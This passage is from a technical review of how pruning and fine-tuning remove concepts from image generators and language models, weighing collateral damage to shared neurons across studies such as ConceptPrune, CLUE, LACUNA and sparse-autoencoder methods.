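| Parachute | 93.5% | 48.3% | 77.2% |
| Golf ball | 98.2% | 62.7% | 81.7% |
| Church | 86.9% | 51.0% | 68.9% |
| French horn | 98.4% | 84.0% | 86.4% |
| Gas pump | 94.7% | 22.5% | 67.9% |

Deng and colleagues report averages of 52.4 per cent for ConceptPrune and 76.7 per cent for Forget-It-All, although the individual figures average 53.7 and 76.4. The unedited model averages about 94 per cent. Under both methods, recognition fell most for the gas pump, which may share features with targeted machines such as the garbage truck. Churches and parachutes, which have little in common with any target, also became much harder to recognise. Such broad losses suggest that pruning damaged parts of the model used for many concepts.

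The difference between the two methods is more reliable than the difference between either and the unedited model, because the methods' figures come from the five-object test and the unedited model's from the ten-object test. Other results suggest that the tests weren't equivalent. The classifier recognised 94.6 per cent of MACE's golf balls after MACE had tried to erase golf balls and nine other objects, but only 81.2 per cent when golf balls were among the objects to keep. Two other fine-tuning methods show the same reversal. Trying to erase golf balls shouldn't make a generator better at drawing them, so the five-object test was probably harder for some other reason, and 94 per cent may be too high a baseline.

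ConceptPrune's losses seem to grow faster than the number of objects removed. Removing one object lowered the others' scores by four or five points, while removing five lowered them by around 40, or perhaps closer to 25 if measured from a lower baseline. This would fit the idea that small losses have little effect on a network until they push some neurons below their thresholds. However, the figures come from different research groups and slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion, so they are weak evidence for any particular rate of growth.

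### What the sparing rule misses

Forget-It-All counts how many target concepts a weight helps draw, but the damage from pruning it depends on how many other concepts it helps draw. Weight A in the example might also help draw eggs or the moon, but the method would still prune it because neither is a target.

A simple calculation shows how often this could happen. Suppose a weight matters for a share q of all concepts, the targets are a random sample of those concepts, and the method flags the weight exactly when it matters. The number of flags s then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of pruning the weight is

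P(1 ≤ s < τ)

With α at 0.6, this gives:

| Share of all concepts that need the weight | Chance of pruning it with 10 targets | Chance of pruning it with 50 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 62% | 90% |
| 80% | 3% | nearly 0% |

The rule protects weights that nearly every concept needs, but with ten targets it would usually prune a weight that half of all concepts need. Adding targets makes the count a better estimate of how widely a weight is used, but the cut-off stays at 60 per cent, so the rule prunes almost every weight that a smaller share of concepts needs. This may explain why Forget-It-All recovers some of the lost quality but not most of it.

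Lowering α would protect more of these weights but also the targets. With α at 0.4, the generator drew recognisable versions of the forgotten objects 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 1.9 per cent at 0.6.

The rule can also spare weights that should be pruned if the targets are related. The weights that several painters share may be the ones that produce brushwork and canvas, which the engineers want to remove. Deng and colleagues needed an α of at least 0.8 to erase five painters' styles properly, whereas 0.6 was enough for the ten objects. With five targets, an α of 0.8 spares only weights flagged for at least four painters, instead of at least three. At that setting, removing all five styles lowered the COCO CLIP score from 31.34 to 30.56.

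With a single target, every flagged weight is flagged for 100 per cent of targets. That exceeds the rule's 60 per cent threshold, so the rule as written would spare them all, and engineers would have to switch it off. Deng and colleagues report that one target, either "naked" or "sexual", is enough to remove explicit content, so the rule may not be needed for that task. In their main test, a detector found 743 exposed body parts in pictures from the unedited generator and 32 after pruning. The COCO CLIP score fell only from 31.34 to 31.18, and FID hardly changed.

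An obvious improvement would be to count flags for concepts to keep as well as for targets. Deng and colleagues took about 11 seconds per concept, so scoring 100 concepts to keep would take less than 20 minutes. This would protect weights that the targets share with those 100 concepts, but not weights that the targets share only with unlisted concepts. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) attributes the limits of methods such as ConceptPrune to polysemantic neurons, and instead uses sparse autoencoders to look for features that are easier to separate.

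### Longer lists of targets

Deng and colleagues tested longer lists of targets by adding 40 ImageNet classes, including German shepherds and toasters. Picture quality declined for every method as the number of targets grew, but most slowly for Forget-It-All, which could remove up to 45 objects by the standards they considered acceptable. They expect that removing hundreds would require much more pruning and noticeably reduce quality, and suggest combining pruning with fine-tuning.

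Forgetting improved with both Forget-It-All and ConceptPrune as the list of objects grew. Some of this improvement may be collateral damage, which the test counts as success because every object in it is a target. When Deng and colleagues used Forget-It-All to remove five objects, those objects remained recognisable in 2.1 per cent of pictures. When they removed five more at the same time, the figure for the original five fell to 0.8 per cent. The difference is small, but pruning to remove gas pumps and churches could well have damaged the model's remaining ability to draw garbage trucks.

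Larger generators may tolerate pruning better. On the larger Stable Diffusion XL, Forget-It-All reduced accuracy on the targets from 91.5 to 3.2 per cent and lowered the CLIP score by about 1.4 points, from 31.83 to 30.46, compared with a drop of nearly 2 points in the ten-object test on the smaller model. Larger networks would lose less if they share fewer weights between concepts, but the two models also differ in other ways, including the number of text encoders. Image quality still fell on the larger model, with FID rising from 13.4 to 17.8.

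### How much do related concepts overlap?

Damage also depends on which concepts are removed. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports that erasing "horse" visibly damages donkeys and zebras, and that more entangled concepts suffer more damage. With an erasure method called STEREO, "castle" had a measured entanglement of 0.27 and scored 31.96, while "dog" had an entanglement of 0.89 and scored 1.81, where a lower score means more damage. These results don't come from pruning, but they suggest that removing the same number of concepts could do very different amounts of damage, depending on which ones are chosen.

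In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) looked for overlap directly. Their method, TRuST, searches the attention layers that connect the prompt to the image. They generate a picture of the concept, calculate how sensitive the picture's CLIP score is to each weight, and select the weights whose sensitivity is more than two standard deviations above average, which they call "concept neurons".

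Seven weights were selected for both "Cat" and "Cat on a Table", 17 only for "Cat", and 20 only for "Cat on a Table". Pruning all the weights selected for "Cat on a Table" would therefore remove seven of the 24 selected for "Cat". One might expect more overlap, since drawing a cat on a table requires drawing a cat. The method probably finds the weights that most affect a particular picture, rather than all the weights needed to draw it. The counts are also surprisingly small for single weights in such a large model. Mansi and colleagues define concept neurons as single weights but also show sensitivities averaged over groups of attention weights, so they may have counted larger units.

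Mansi and colleagues also tried switching the selected weights off. Switching off 23 weights for Van Gogh removed the style but damaged unrelated pictures, such as one of a realistic man. They suspect that those weights also served other concepts. Switching off 14 weights for "Dog" didn't stop the generator from drawing dogs, and they conclude that information about dogs is spread over the rest of the network. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence consists of example pictures, with no measurements of how often each problem occurs.

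TRuST therefore fine-tunes the selected weights and repeats the selection after every step, because the most sensitive weights change as the model changes. The training also penalizes the model for getting worse at 80 everyday concepts. Without this penalty, erasing "Dog" damaged "Cat", while mountains and rocks looked the same as before. To check whether the penalty protected only the concepts it covered, Mansi and colleagues applied it to 40 of the 80 and tested the other 40. The CLIP score fell by about 0.2 points on the 40 concepts left out of the penalty, compared with 0.5 points on the 40 it covered.

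Careful pruning sometimes preserves at least as much quality as fine-tuning. When Mansi and colleagues erased nudity with TRuST, a fine-tuning method, the general CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 30.95 with one version and to 30.43 with another. Forget-It-All, a pruning method, lost less on a similar task, though the two groups used different versions of Stable Diffusion. TRuST changed FID by 0.03 or less, which was much better than most of the other methods in its own comparison. Its advantage may be greater when more concepts are erased. After it erased ten harmful concepts, including violence, blood and alcohol, the generator still drew the concepts it was meant to keep 97.2 per cent of the time, but it also drew the erased ones in 9.4 per cent of cases.

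Some damage to related material remained even with fine-tuning. Mansi and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, then tested the model with 300 prompts for various objects in that style. The score for the style fell from 0.883 to 0.183, but the score for the objects also fell, from 0.933 to 0.817. The losses were concentrated in natural subjects such as roses, other flowers and trees, which Van Gogh often painted.

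## Can the neurons behind one skill be separated from the shared ones?

Researchers have also removed hidden neurons from image classifiers and language models and measured which abilities got worse. Broad skills separate fairly well. For example, a language model can lose most of its ability to predict computer code while keeping most of its ability to predict other text. Skill in a single programming language is harder to isolate. But in most of these experiments, researchers tested only one or two abilities besides the target, so much of what the removed neurons did remains unknown.

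### Single units in image classifiers

One might expect a classifier to depend most on units that respond to a single class, such as a unit for churches. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on three networks, the largest of them trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They measured how selective each unit was with an index inspired by neuroscience:

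selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. Morcos and colleagues then set single units to zero and recorded how much the network's error rose.

Selective units mattered no more than others. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

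For pruning, though, total error is the wrong measure. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 equally common classes. Removing a unit that reduces accuracy on one class to zero lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, while removing a unit that lowers accuracy on every class by one point lowers overall accuracy by a full point. The first unit would be ideal for unlearning a class, but by total error it looks only a tenth as important.

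*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports the damage class by class. Removing a single unit hardly changed overall accuracy but could seriously harm particular classes. A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to the overall damage, but a good guide to whether the unit mattered for individual classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that some units matter for most classes, some for specific classes and some hardly at all.

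A high selectivity score doesn't guarantee that a unit serves only one class. With ten classes, a unit that averages 9 on churches and 1 on everything else scores 0.8, and so does a unit that averages 10 on both churches and golf balls and 0 on the other eight. Removing the second unit to make the network forget churches would probably also impair its recognition of golf balls.

Selectivity also depends on how the network was trained. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, made units less selective and networks more robust to losing units. Both effects might make it harder to remove a single class by pruning, though the researchers didn't test this.

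### Learning which weights a task needs

Most skills depend on many units, and removing units one at a time can miss this. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) instead keeps the trained weights fixed and trains a mask that switches each weight on or off, so that the network performs one task with as few weights as possible. Comparing the masks for two tasks then shows which weights both tasks use.

When a network learned to add two separate pairs of numbers, it tended to use different weights for each pair, although one set of weights could have done both additions. This duplication makes pruning more selective, because deleting one copy leaves the other intact. But it also makes a skill harder to remove completely, because engineers have to find every copy. A mask may miss some, because training the mask only has to find one set of weights that can do the task.

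### Pruning code from language models

Pochinkov and Schoots score hidden neurons by how active they are. The activations of most feed-forward neurons cluster around zero, so they treat zero as the value that carries no information and measure how far each neuron departs from it. They tried four measures of importance. The table applies them to two imaginary neurons, one that is silent except on 1 per cent of tokens, where it reaches 10, and one that always has an activation of 0.1:

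| Measure | Usually silent neuron | Constant neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens with a positive activation | 0.01 | 1 |
| Average absolute activation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Root mean square of the activation | 1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of the activation | about 1 | 0 |

The average absolute activation worked most reliably, so they used it in their main experiments, although it can't distinguish these two neurons. They calculate it on both datasets and take the ratio:

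score = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Using a ratio protects neurons that are highly active on both code and other text. A neuron that averages 5 on code and 4 on other text scores about 1.25. One that averages 0.5 on code and 0.05 on other text scores about 10, so it is pruned first, even though the difference between its two averages is smaller.

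Pochinkov and Schoots delete the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest scores, then run both datasets through the pruned model and score the remaining neurons again, because other parts of a model sometimes take over the function of deleted neurons. Rescoring gave slightly better results than choosing all the neurons at the start.

Code separated fairly well from general text in the largest OPT model, but results for other pairs of skills depended on how closely related they were. Python was harder to separate from code in general than code was from text. The test may account for part of this difficulty, because the general code dataset includes Python. Unless the researchers filtered it out, some of the loss they counted as damage to general coding was the intended loss of Python.

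Birds were easy to separate from the other ImageNet classes in an image classifier, whereas removing the English springer from an image generator harmed other dog breeds. But the bird experiment removed all the birds together. Features such as beaks and feathers are useful mainly for birds, so losing them did little damage to other classes. Removing only one species would probably have harmed the other birds that share those features.

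### What an average can hide

In another test, Pochinkov and Schoots used pruning to remove single classes from a classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy on rockets fell from 93.9 per cent to zero, while accuracy on the retained classes fell only from 89.8 to 89.4 per cent. A model retrained without rockets scored 90.1 per cent on the retained classes. By this measure, pruning was almost as good as retraining and better than the five other methods compared.

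However, a loss of 0.4 points averaged over 99 classes could mean that one class lost about 40 points and the others lost nothing. The average can't show whether pruning the neurons for rockets badly hurt performance on, say, skyscrapers.

The same problem affects the choice of neurons, because pruning by the ratio of average activation on code to average activation on general text protects common uses of a neuron much better than rare ones. Suppose a polysemantic neuron has an activation of 1 on 5 per cent of code tokens, and also on one in 1,000 tokens of general text because it detects a rare concept. Its averages are 0.05 and 0.001, so its score is about 50 and the method deletes it early. The model may rely heavily on this neuron for the rare concept, but deleting it would hardly change accuracy on general text.

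Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether their method removes a language model's knowledge of programming or only its ability to handle text formatted like code. This is also unclear, because either loss would lower accuracy on the forget set.

### Which neurons separate best?

Feed-forward neurons were often more specialised than attention neurons. As a measure of selectivity, Pochinkov and Schoots took the largest gap, at any stage of pruning, between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on general text:

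| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Pythia is the only one of the four models trained without dropout, which randomly switches neurons off. Pochinkov and Schoots expected dropout to make skills harder to separate by spreading them over redundant neurons, but the results suggested the opposite. They now suspect that dropout makes neurons more specialised. Since the models also differ in their training data and design, the comparison is only weak evidence for that explanation.

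Pruning attention neurons was enough to reduce toxic language in GPT-2 Large. Removing 6.5 per cent of them reduced the share of toxic comments the model generated from 3.5 to 0.3 per cent, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 18.0 to 18.5. In Llama 2 7B, removing 0.5 per cent of both kinds of neuron reduced the share from 1.5 per cent to zero. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 33.6 to 33.0 per cent.

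### Neurons that respond to religion, age and race

Some later studies prune far fewer neurons. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, looked for the neurons behind demographic bias in two small Llama models and in Salamandra-2B, a model trained on a large amount of Spanish. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "Christian" and "Muslim" in a sentence about a job applicant. A neuron's score for religion is the average difference between its activations on the two prompts, ignoring the sign:

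BiasScore = average over pairs of | μ(first prompt) − μ(second prompt) |

Here μ is the neuron's average activation over all the tokens of a prompt. The researchers deleted between one and 40 of the highest-scoring neurons and tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Some questions give too little information to answer, so choosing the stereotyped answer indicates bias. The bias score is positive when the model leans towards stereotypes and negative when it leans away from them.

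Deleting these neurons changed the bias without reliably reducing it:

| Model and neurons deleted | Bias score, too little information | Bias score, enough information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, none | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

Martra and colleagues attribute this to the score's lack of a sign. A neuron that strengthens a stereotype can have the same score as one that suppresses it, so the method deletes both. They suggest using prompts for which the biased answer is known in advance, so that a future score could distinguish the two.

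Four pruned versions of the smaller Llama model kept, on average, 99.49 per cent of their original performance on general tests, and Martra and colleagues conclude that bias and general ability depend on separable circuits. But those four versions had each lost only 5 or 20 of the model's 131,072 feed-forward neurons, and the general tests didn't include the version that had lost 40. The researchers also didn't compare these results with the effect of deleting random neurons, which might have left general abilities just as intact. The results therefore don't show that the chosen neurons were specific to bias.

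The neurons also weren't specific to one kind of bias. Martra and colleagues compared the top 1 per cent of neurons for each demographic category using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons that two sets share by the number in either set. In the Llama models it ranged from 0.204 to 0.324. They infer that 66 to 88 per cent of each category's neurons are unique to it, but the index gives a different answer. If two sets of equal size have a Jaccard index of J, the share of each set that also belongs to the other is

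2J / (1 + J)

For these values, that is between 34 and 49 per cent, whereas two random sets of this size would share about 1 per cent. The overlap with even one other category is therefore substantial, and there are four other categories.

Deleting neurons for one category could also affect another. When the researchers deleted five age neurons from Salamandra, its religion score on ambiguous Spanish questions moved from −9.72 to −14.81 per cent. Deleting 20 instead moved it to −7.87 per cent.

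### The same bias in different contexts

In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) found that the neurons behind one bias can also vary with the situation. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct how much to offer a seller for various products and changed only the seller's name. The model suggested lower prices when the seller had a name that Americans associate with Black people. Before pruning, the gap averaged −0.59 standard deviations.

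For each prompt, they ranked neurons by a score that combines activations and weights. They pruned those in the top 40 per cent for Black-associated names but outside the top 35 per cent for white-associated names. The result depended on where they had looked for the neurons:

| Source of the pruned neurons | Average gap after pruning |
|---|---|
| The same purchase prompt | +0.07 |
| Nine other purchase prompts | −0.20 |
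| Prompts about services, activities and finance | −0.37 |

Only 12 to 16 per cent of the neurons selected for the other contexts were also selected for purchases. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each context. As with the network that used separate weights for two additions, a method that finds one copy of a behaviour can miss the others.

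The differences in the table may exaggerate how specific the bias is. In the second and third rows, the researchers pruned only neurons selected for all nine relevant prompts. This left fewer neurons to prune, which could partly explain the weaker effect.

Little is known about how much this pruning damages other abilities. When the researchers pruned for a single prompt, their rule selected at least 5 per cent of neurons, because removing a top 35 per cent from a top 40 per cent always leaves at least that many. Yet their main check on the pruned model was whether its prices stayed within the range of the original ones. At least 98 per cent did, but a model could pass this test after losing many abilities unrelated to prices.

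### Two hundred neurons for grammar

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, such as "has" and "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". They found that a small set of about 200 feed-forward neurons was enough to account for almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

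To find the neurons behind subject-verb agreement, the researchers compared sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. They multiplied the change in each neuron's activation by an estimate of how strongly that activation affects the verb form, and kept the neurons with the highest scores. Such a set is called a *circuit*, a small part of the network that accounts for its behaviour on a task.

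Two measures show how well a circuit C does this. Let m be the difference between the model's scores for the correct and the incorrect verb:

faithfulness = (m with only C intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

completeness = (m with only C ablated − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

Suppose the difference is 4 in the full model and 0 when the researchers ablate all the feed-forward neurons. If it is 3.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.95. If it is 0.2 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

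Both measures use only sentences from the grammar task, so neither shows whether the neurons are used only for that task. A neuron in the circuit that detects plural nouns could also help the model choose between "it" and "they", or translate a sentence into French, and the circuit would score just as well. To find out, researchers would have to ablate all 200 neurons and measure the model's other abilities.

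The circuit may also leave out neurons that the task needs. Arora and colleagues used mean ablation, which sets neurons to their average values and so preserves whatever is the same in all the test sentences. If every sentence needs a verb next, a neuron that signals "a verb comes next" still does so at its average value, and the circuit can leave it out. The 200 neurons are mainly those that distinguish singular from plural.

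A small circuit could still make selective pruning easier. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons. If it had 10,000 skills that each used 200 of them, the average neuron would serve

10,000 × 200 / 458,752 ≈ 4.4 skills

So most neurons would be shared, even though every circuit was tiny. But if the sharing were random, deleting one circuit would remove only 200 × 200 / 458,752 neurons from each of the other circuits on average, less than a tenth of a neuron. Deletion does serious damage when two skills have many neurons in common, which is most likely for related skills, such as choosing verbs and choosing pronouns.

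### Sorting units into forget, retain and conflict

*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for shared units directly. It finds one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set, then works out which units it could remove to break the first circuit without breaking the second.

To do this, they translate each circuit into logic. If a unit needs all of its inputs, it acts as an AND gate, and if any one input is enough, it acts as an OR gate. Each unit gets the value 1 if it should stay and 0 if it should change. A program then searches for values that satisfy

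Φ = Φ_f ∧ Φ_r ∧ ¬output_f ∧ output_r

Φ_f and Φ_r describe the forget and retain circuits, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The formula requires the forget circuit to fail and the retain circuit to work.

Suppose we want a model to forget one skill, which needs both units A and B, and keep another, which needs both B and C. Changing A breaks the first skill and leaves the second intact, so there is no conflict even though the skills share B. If either A or B were enough for the first skill, both would have to change to break it. But the second skill needs B, so B would be a *conflict* unit. Two skills can therefore share a unit without conflict if the one to be forgotten also needs a unit that the other doesn't.

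In most of their tests, Chen and colleagues found many more conflict units than units they could change safely. For questions about cyberattacks, the shares depended on which skill they wanted to keep:

| Skill to keep | Forget units | Conflict units |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 15.7% | 32.3% |
| Recognising positive or negative sentiment | 3.7% | 44.2% |
| Judging whether one text follows from another | 5.0% | 43.1% |
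| Logical operations | 3.9% | 44.1% |

In each row, the two figures add up to about 48 per cent, which suggests that the same units were involved each time. Between 67 and 92 per cent of these units conflicted with the skill that was meant to be kept.

These figures probably overstate how much single neurons conflict. *CLUE* uses "neuron" for larger components of a circuit, such as a feed-forward layer or one of the matrices in an attention head. A feed-forward layer with thousands of neurons could therefore count as a conflict unit even if no single neuron in it served both skills. *CLUE* also makes conflicts more likely by treating units that simply add up their inputs as OR gates in the forget circuit and AND gates in the retain circuit. This requires every input to be changed in the forget circuit and every input to be kept in the retain circuit.

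Pruning the conflict units would damage the skill being kept, so Chen and colleagues fine-tune them instead. They train the forget units only to forget the unwanted skill, and the conflict units both to forget that skill and to retain the other. When they used this method to remove the ability to answer the cyberattack questions while keeping sentiment, accuracy on the questions fell from 55.5 to 26.7 per cent. Accuracy on sentiment rose from 72.7 to 91 per cent, because the training included it.

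But average accuracy on a range of other tasks fell from 62.4 to 38.8 per cent, so protecting one skill evidently did little for the rest. The best rival method did about as badly, at 38.4 per cent. When Chen and colleagues added more skills to the retain set, general ability improved but the model forgot less, which they attribute to there being more conflict units. Deng and colleagues found a similar trade-off in image generators, where sparing more of the shared weights made the targets easier to draw again.

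### Does it help to find the right neurons?

The case for careful selection assumes that a model stores a piece of knowledge in particular places and that changing those places is the best way to remove it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, using language models that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. They wanted the models to forget a tenth of this material.

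They worked with the outgoing weights of hidden neurons, the columns of W₂. Three existing methods ranked the neurons by how relevant they seemed to the target facts, and the researchers fine-tuned only the top 10 per cent. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a random 10 per cent. They scored each result by the area under a forget-retain curve, where higher is better:

| Neurons chosen by | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
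|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random choice did best in both models, though its lead over WAGLE in Llama was no larger than the variation between random choices. MemFlex and WAGLE were at some disadvantage because Lee and colleagues had to adapt them from selecting other units.

The three methods might have picked the wrong neurons. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues decided in advance which neurons would be used to learn the facts to be forgotten. They first trained a model on the facts to keep, then taught it the remaining facts by changing only the outgoing weights of a random 10 per cent of its neurons. Finally, they tried to make it forget the remaining facts by fine-tuning either the same neurons or a different random 10 per cent.

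Lee and colleagues tried four kinds of unlearning on two models and found no statistically significant difference between changing the neurons that held the facts and changing other neurons. With one method, for instance, Llama averaged 0.619 in the first case and 0.625 in the second. Fine-tuning seems able to cancel a stored fact's effect by changing other parts of the network.

Pruning doesn't train the remaining weights to compensate, so deleting neurons unrelated to a fact probably won't remove that fact from the model. The results are therefore evidence against restricting fine-tuning to selected neurons, but they don't show that pruning works equally well whichever neurons are deleted.

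There is also evidence that it matters which part of a model is fine-tuned. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, targeted the components that look up facts, using questions about sport and a general collection of facts. This caused fewer side effects than other methods and made the facts harder to relearn. They chose these components using an account of how the model retrieves a fact, whereas the methods Lee and colleagues tested rank neurons by scores.

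### Facts planted in known weights

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) measured how often unlearning methods change the right weights. In an ordinary model, nobody knows which weights those are, and comparing two methods' answers would only show whether they agree. The paper also cites earlier work in which the neurons identified for one memorised passage were largely the same as those identified for other passages.

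They therefore trained two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided 1,200 people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5 per cent of a pool containing most of the model's weights, with no overlap between groups. Training text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. Three groups were to be forgotten and the other three kept.

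After unlearning, the researchers measured how well the changes to the weights revealed where the forgotten details had been. Their score is the probability that a random weight from the set that held those details shows more sign of targeted change than a random weight from outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They tried several ways of measuring change and used the best result for each method.

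For email addresses in the smaller model, none of the three existing methods did much better than chance. The best was SimNPO, which fine-tunes the model to avoid the unwanted answers. It scored 0.515, compared with 0.915 for a method that knew the right weights in advance. SimNPO still made the model forget the addresses almost as well as that method did, so a model can stop giving an answer without much change specifically to the weights that store it.

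The method that was given the right weights used very simple fine-tuning, yet it made the model forget the most. It also preserved more of the details meant to be kept and did less harm to general ability than SimNPO. Lee and colleagues found no advantage in knowing the location, but the two results may not conflict, because Lee and colleagues compared the right neurons with random ones under the same method, while Boglioni and colleagues compared different unlearning methods. To settle the question, Boglioni and colleagues would have to run their simple method on an equally large random set of weights.

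Deleting the weights that store a concept can sometimes remove the model's knowledge of it. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) describes hundreds of "concept vectors" in two language models, each a set of weights that encodes a concrete concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but ablating them directly removed the associated knowledge. However, vectors that clearly encode one concept are probably among the easiest targets, so these concepts may not be typical of the ones engineers want to remove.

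The planted facts are a harder case, even though their location is known exactly. Both research groups planted them in randomly chosen weights of models that had already learned to write. The models already used those weights for other things, and presumably still used them for much of the same after the planting. In *LACUNA*, the facts about the people to be forgotten are in three groups of weights, which make up 15 per cent of the weights available for planting. Setting them all to zero would erase the email addresses, along with whatever the model had used those weights for before. Restoring the weights to their values from before the planting would be much safer, but engineers can't do that with a concept the model learned alongside everything else.

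## Does removing features instead of neurons avoid the damage?

The weights that encode a concept usually have other functions too, so researchers have tried targeting units smaller than a neuron. Some methods act on only part of a neuron's activation range, and others remove a feature that many neurons represent together. Both usually cause less collateral damage than removing whole neurons. But the most precise versions check each input while the network runs, so they are more like a filter than pruning, and building the same precision into the weights is harder.

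### Removing part of a neuron's range

A neuron that responds to both business news and sports news may respond to them with different strengths. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, used this difference to limit the damage. They use "neuron" to mean one entry in the list of numbers that a whole layer passes on, not a hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. In GPT-2, the sets of neurons most active for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60 per cent. But a neuron's activations for one category of text roughly followed a bell curve, and the curves for different categories often had different centres.

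For each neuron, they calculate the average activation μ and the standard deviation σ on texts about the target. They then set the neuron to zero only when its activation h falls in the range

μ − 2.5σ ≤ h ≤ μ + 2.5σ

which covers almost 99 per cent of a bell curve. At any other activation, the neuron works as usual.

They tested this on models that sort texts into categories, such as the four topics of AG News or the 14 subjects of DBpedia. They applied it to half of the neurons in one late layer of GPT-2 and to 30 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost:

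| Model and texts | Whole neurons: target | Whole neurons: other categories | Ranges: target | Ranges: other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG News | 87.1 | 15.5 | 84.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | 81.0 | 15.4 | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG News | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama, DBpedia | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |

In GPT-2, the range method removed most of the collateral damage on DBpedia and over half of it on AG News. It helped much less in Llama, which still lost 66 points on every other subject, so the forgetting was hardly selective. Llama's general ability held up better. With DBpedia, zeroing whole neurons raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.0 to 12.2, while zeroing ranges raised it only to 7.9.

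The remaining damage probably comes from overlapping curves. If a second concept has the same standard deviation as the target and its average activation is four standard deviations from the target's, the range includes 7 per cent of its activations. At a distance of 2.5 it includes half, and at a distance of one it includes 93 per cent, which is little better than deleting the neuron. When Haider and colleagues tried to remove one of the two categories of film review from Llama, the range method made almost no difference to the other category.

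Zeroing activation ranges worked better on single words. In a test of removing Llama's ability to predict the word "they", zeroing whole neurons lowered Llama's score by 50 points on "they" and 40 on other pronouns. Zeroing ranges lowered it by 61 points on "they" and 9 on other pronouns.

Removing a direction from Llama for each news topic was far worse than either method. Scores on the other topics fell by 92 to 100 points, and perplexity rose by more than 900. In the worked cases, removing a direction did little harm when it represented a single concept, so the news-topic directions probably carried much more than the topic. Removing directions instead of neurons therefore helps only if engineers can find directions that match the concepts they want to remove.

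### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Sparse autoencoders look for those directions without a list of concepts. The network under study stays fixed, and researchers train a small second network on its activations. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, did this for Stable Diffusion. At each position in the image, a layer of the denoiser produces a list x of 1,280 activations. The encoder turns x into a longer list z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from it:

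z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so only a few entries are active at a time. Each entry is one learned feature, and column i of W_dec, written dᵢ, is its direction. Training lowers

L = |x − x̂|² + αL_aux

The first term is the reconstruction error. L_aux, weighted by α, is the error of a reconstruction that uses only long-inactive features. This second term stops part of the dictionary from going unused. Other designs replace TopK with a ReLU and a penalty on active features.

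Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features. It doesn't directly reward features that match human concepts, though researchers hope that such features give the most compact description of the data.

### Suppressing a feature

To suppress feature i, engineers change its value from zᵢ to zᵢ′ and decode the result. They also add back the reconstruction error x − x̂, so everything cancels except the change they wanted:

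x′ = x + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ

If the feature is inactive and zᵢ′ is also zero, nothing changes. This is an advantage over removing a direction, which alters every input that has a nonzero component along it.

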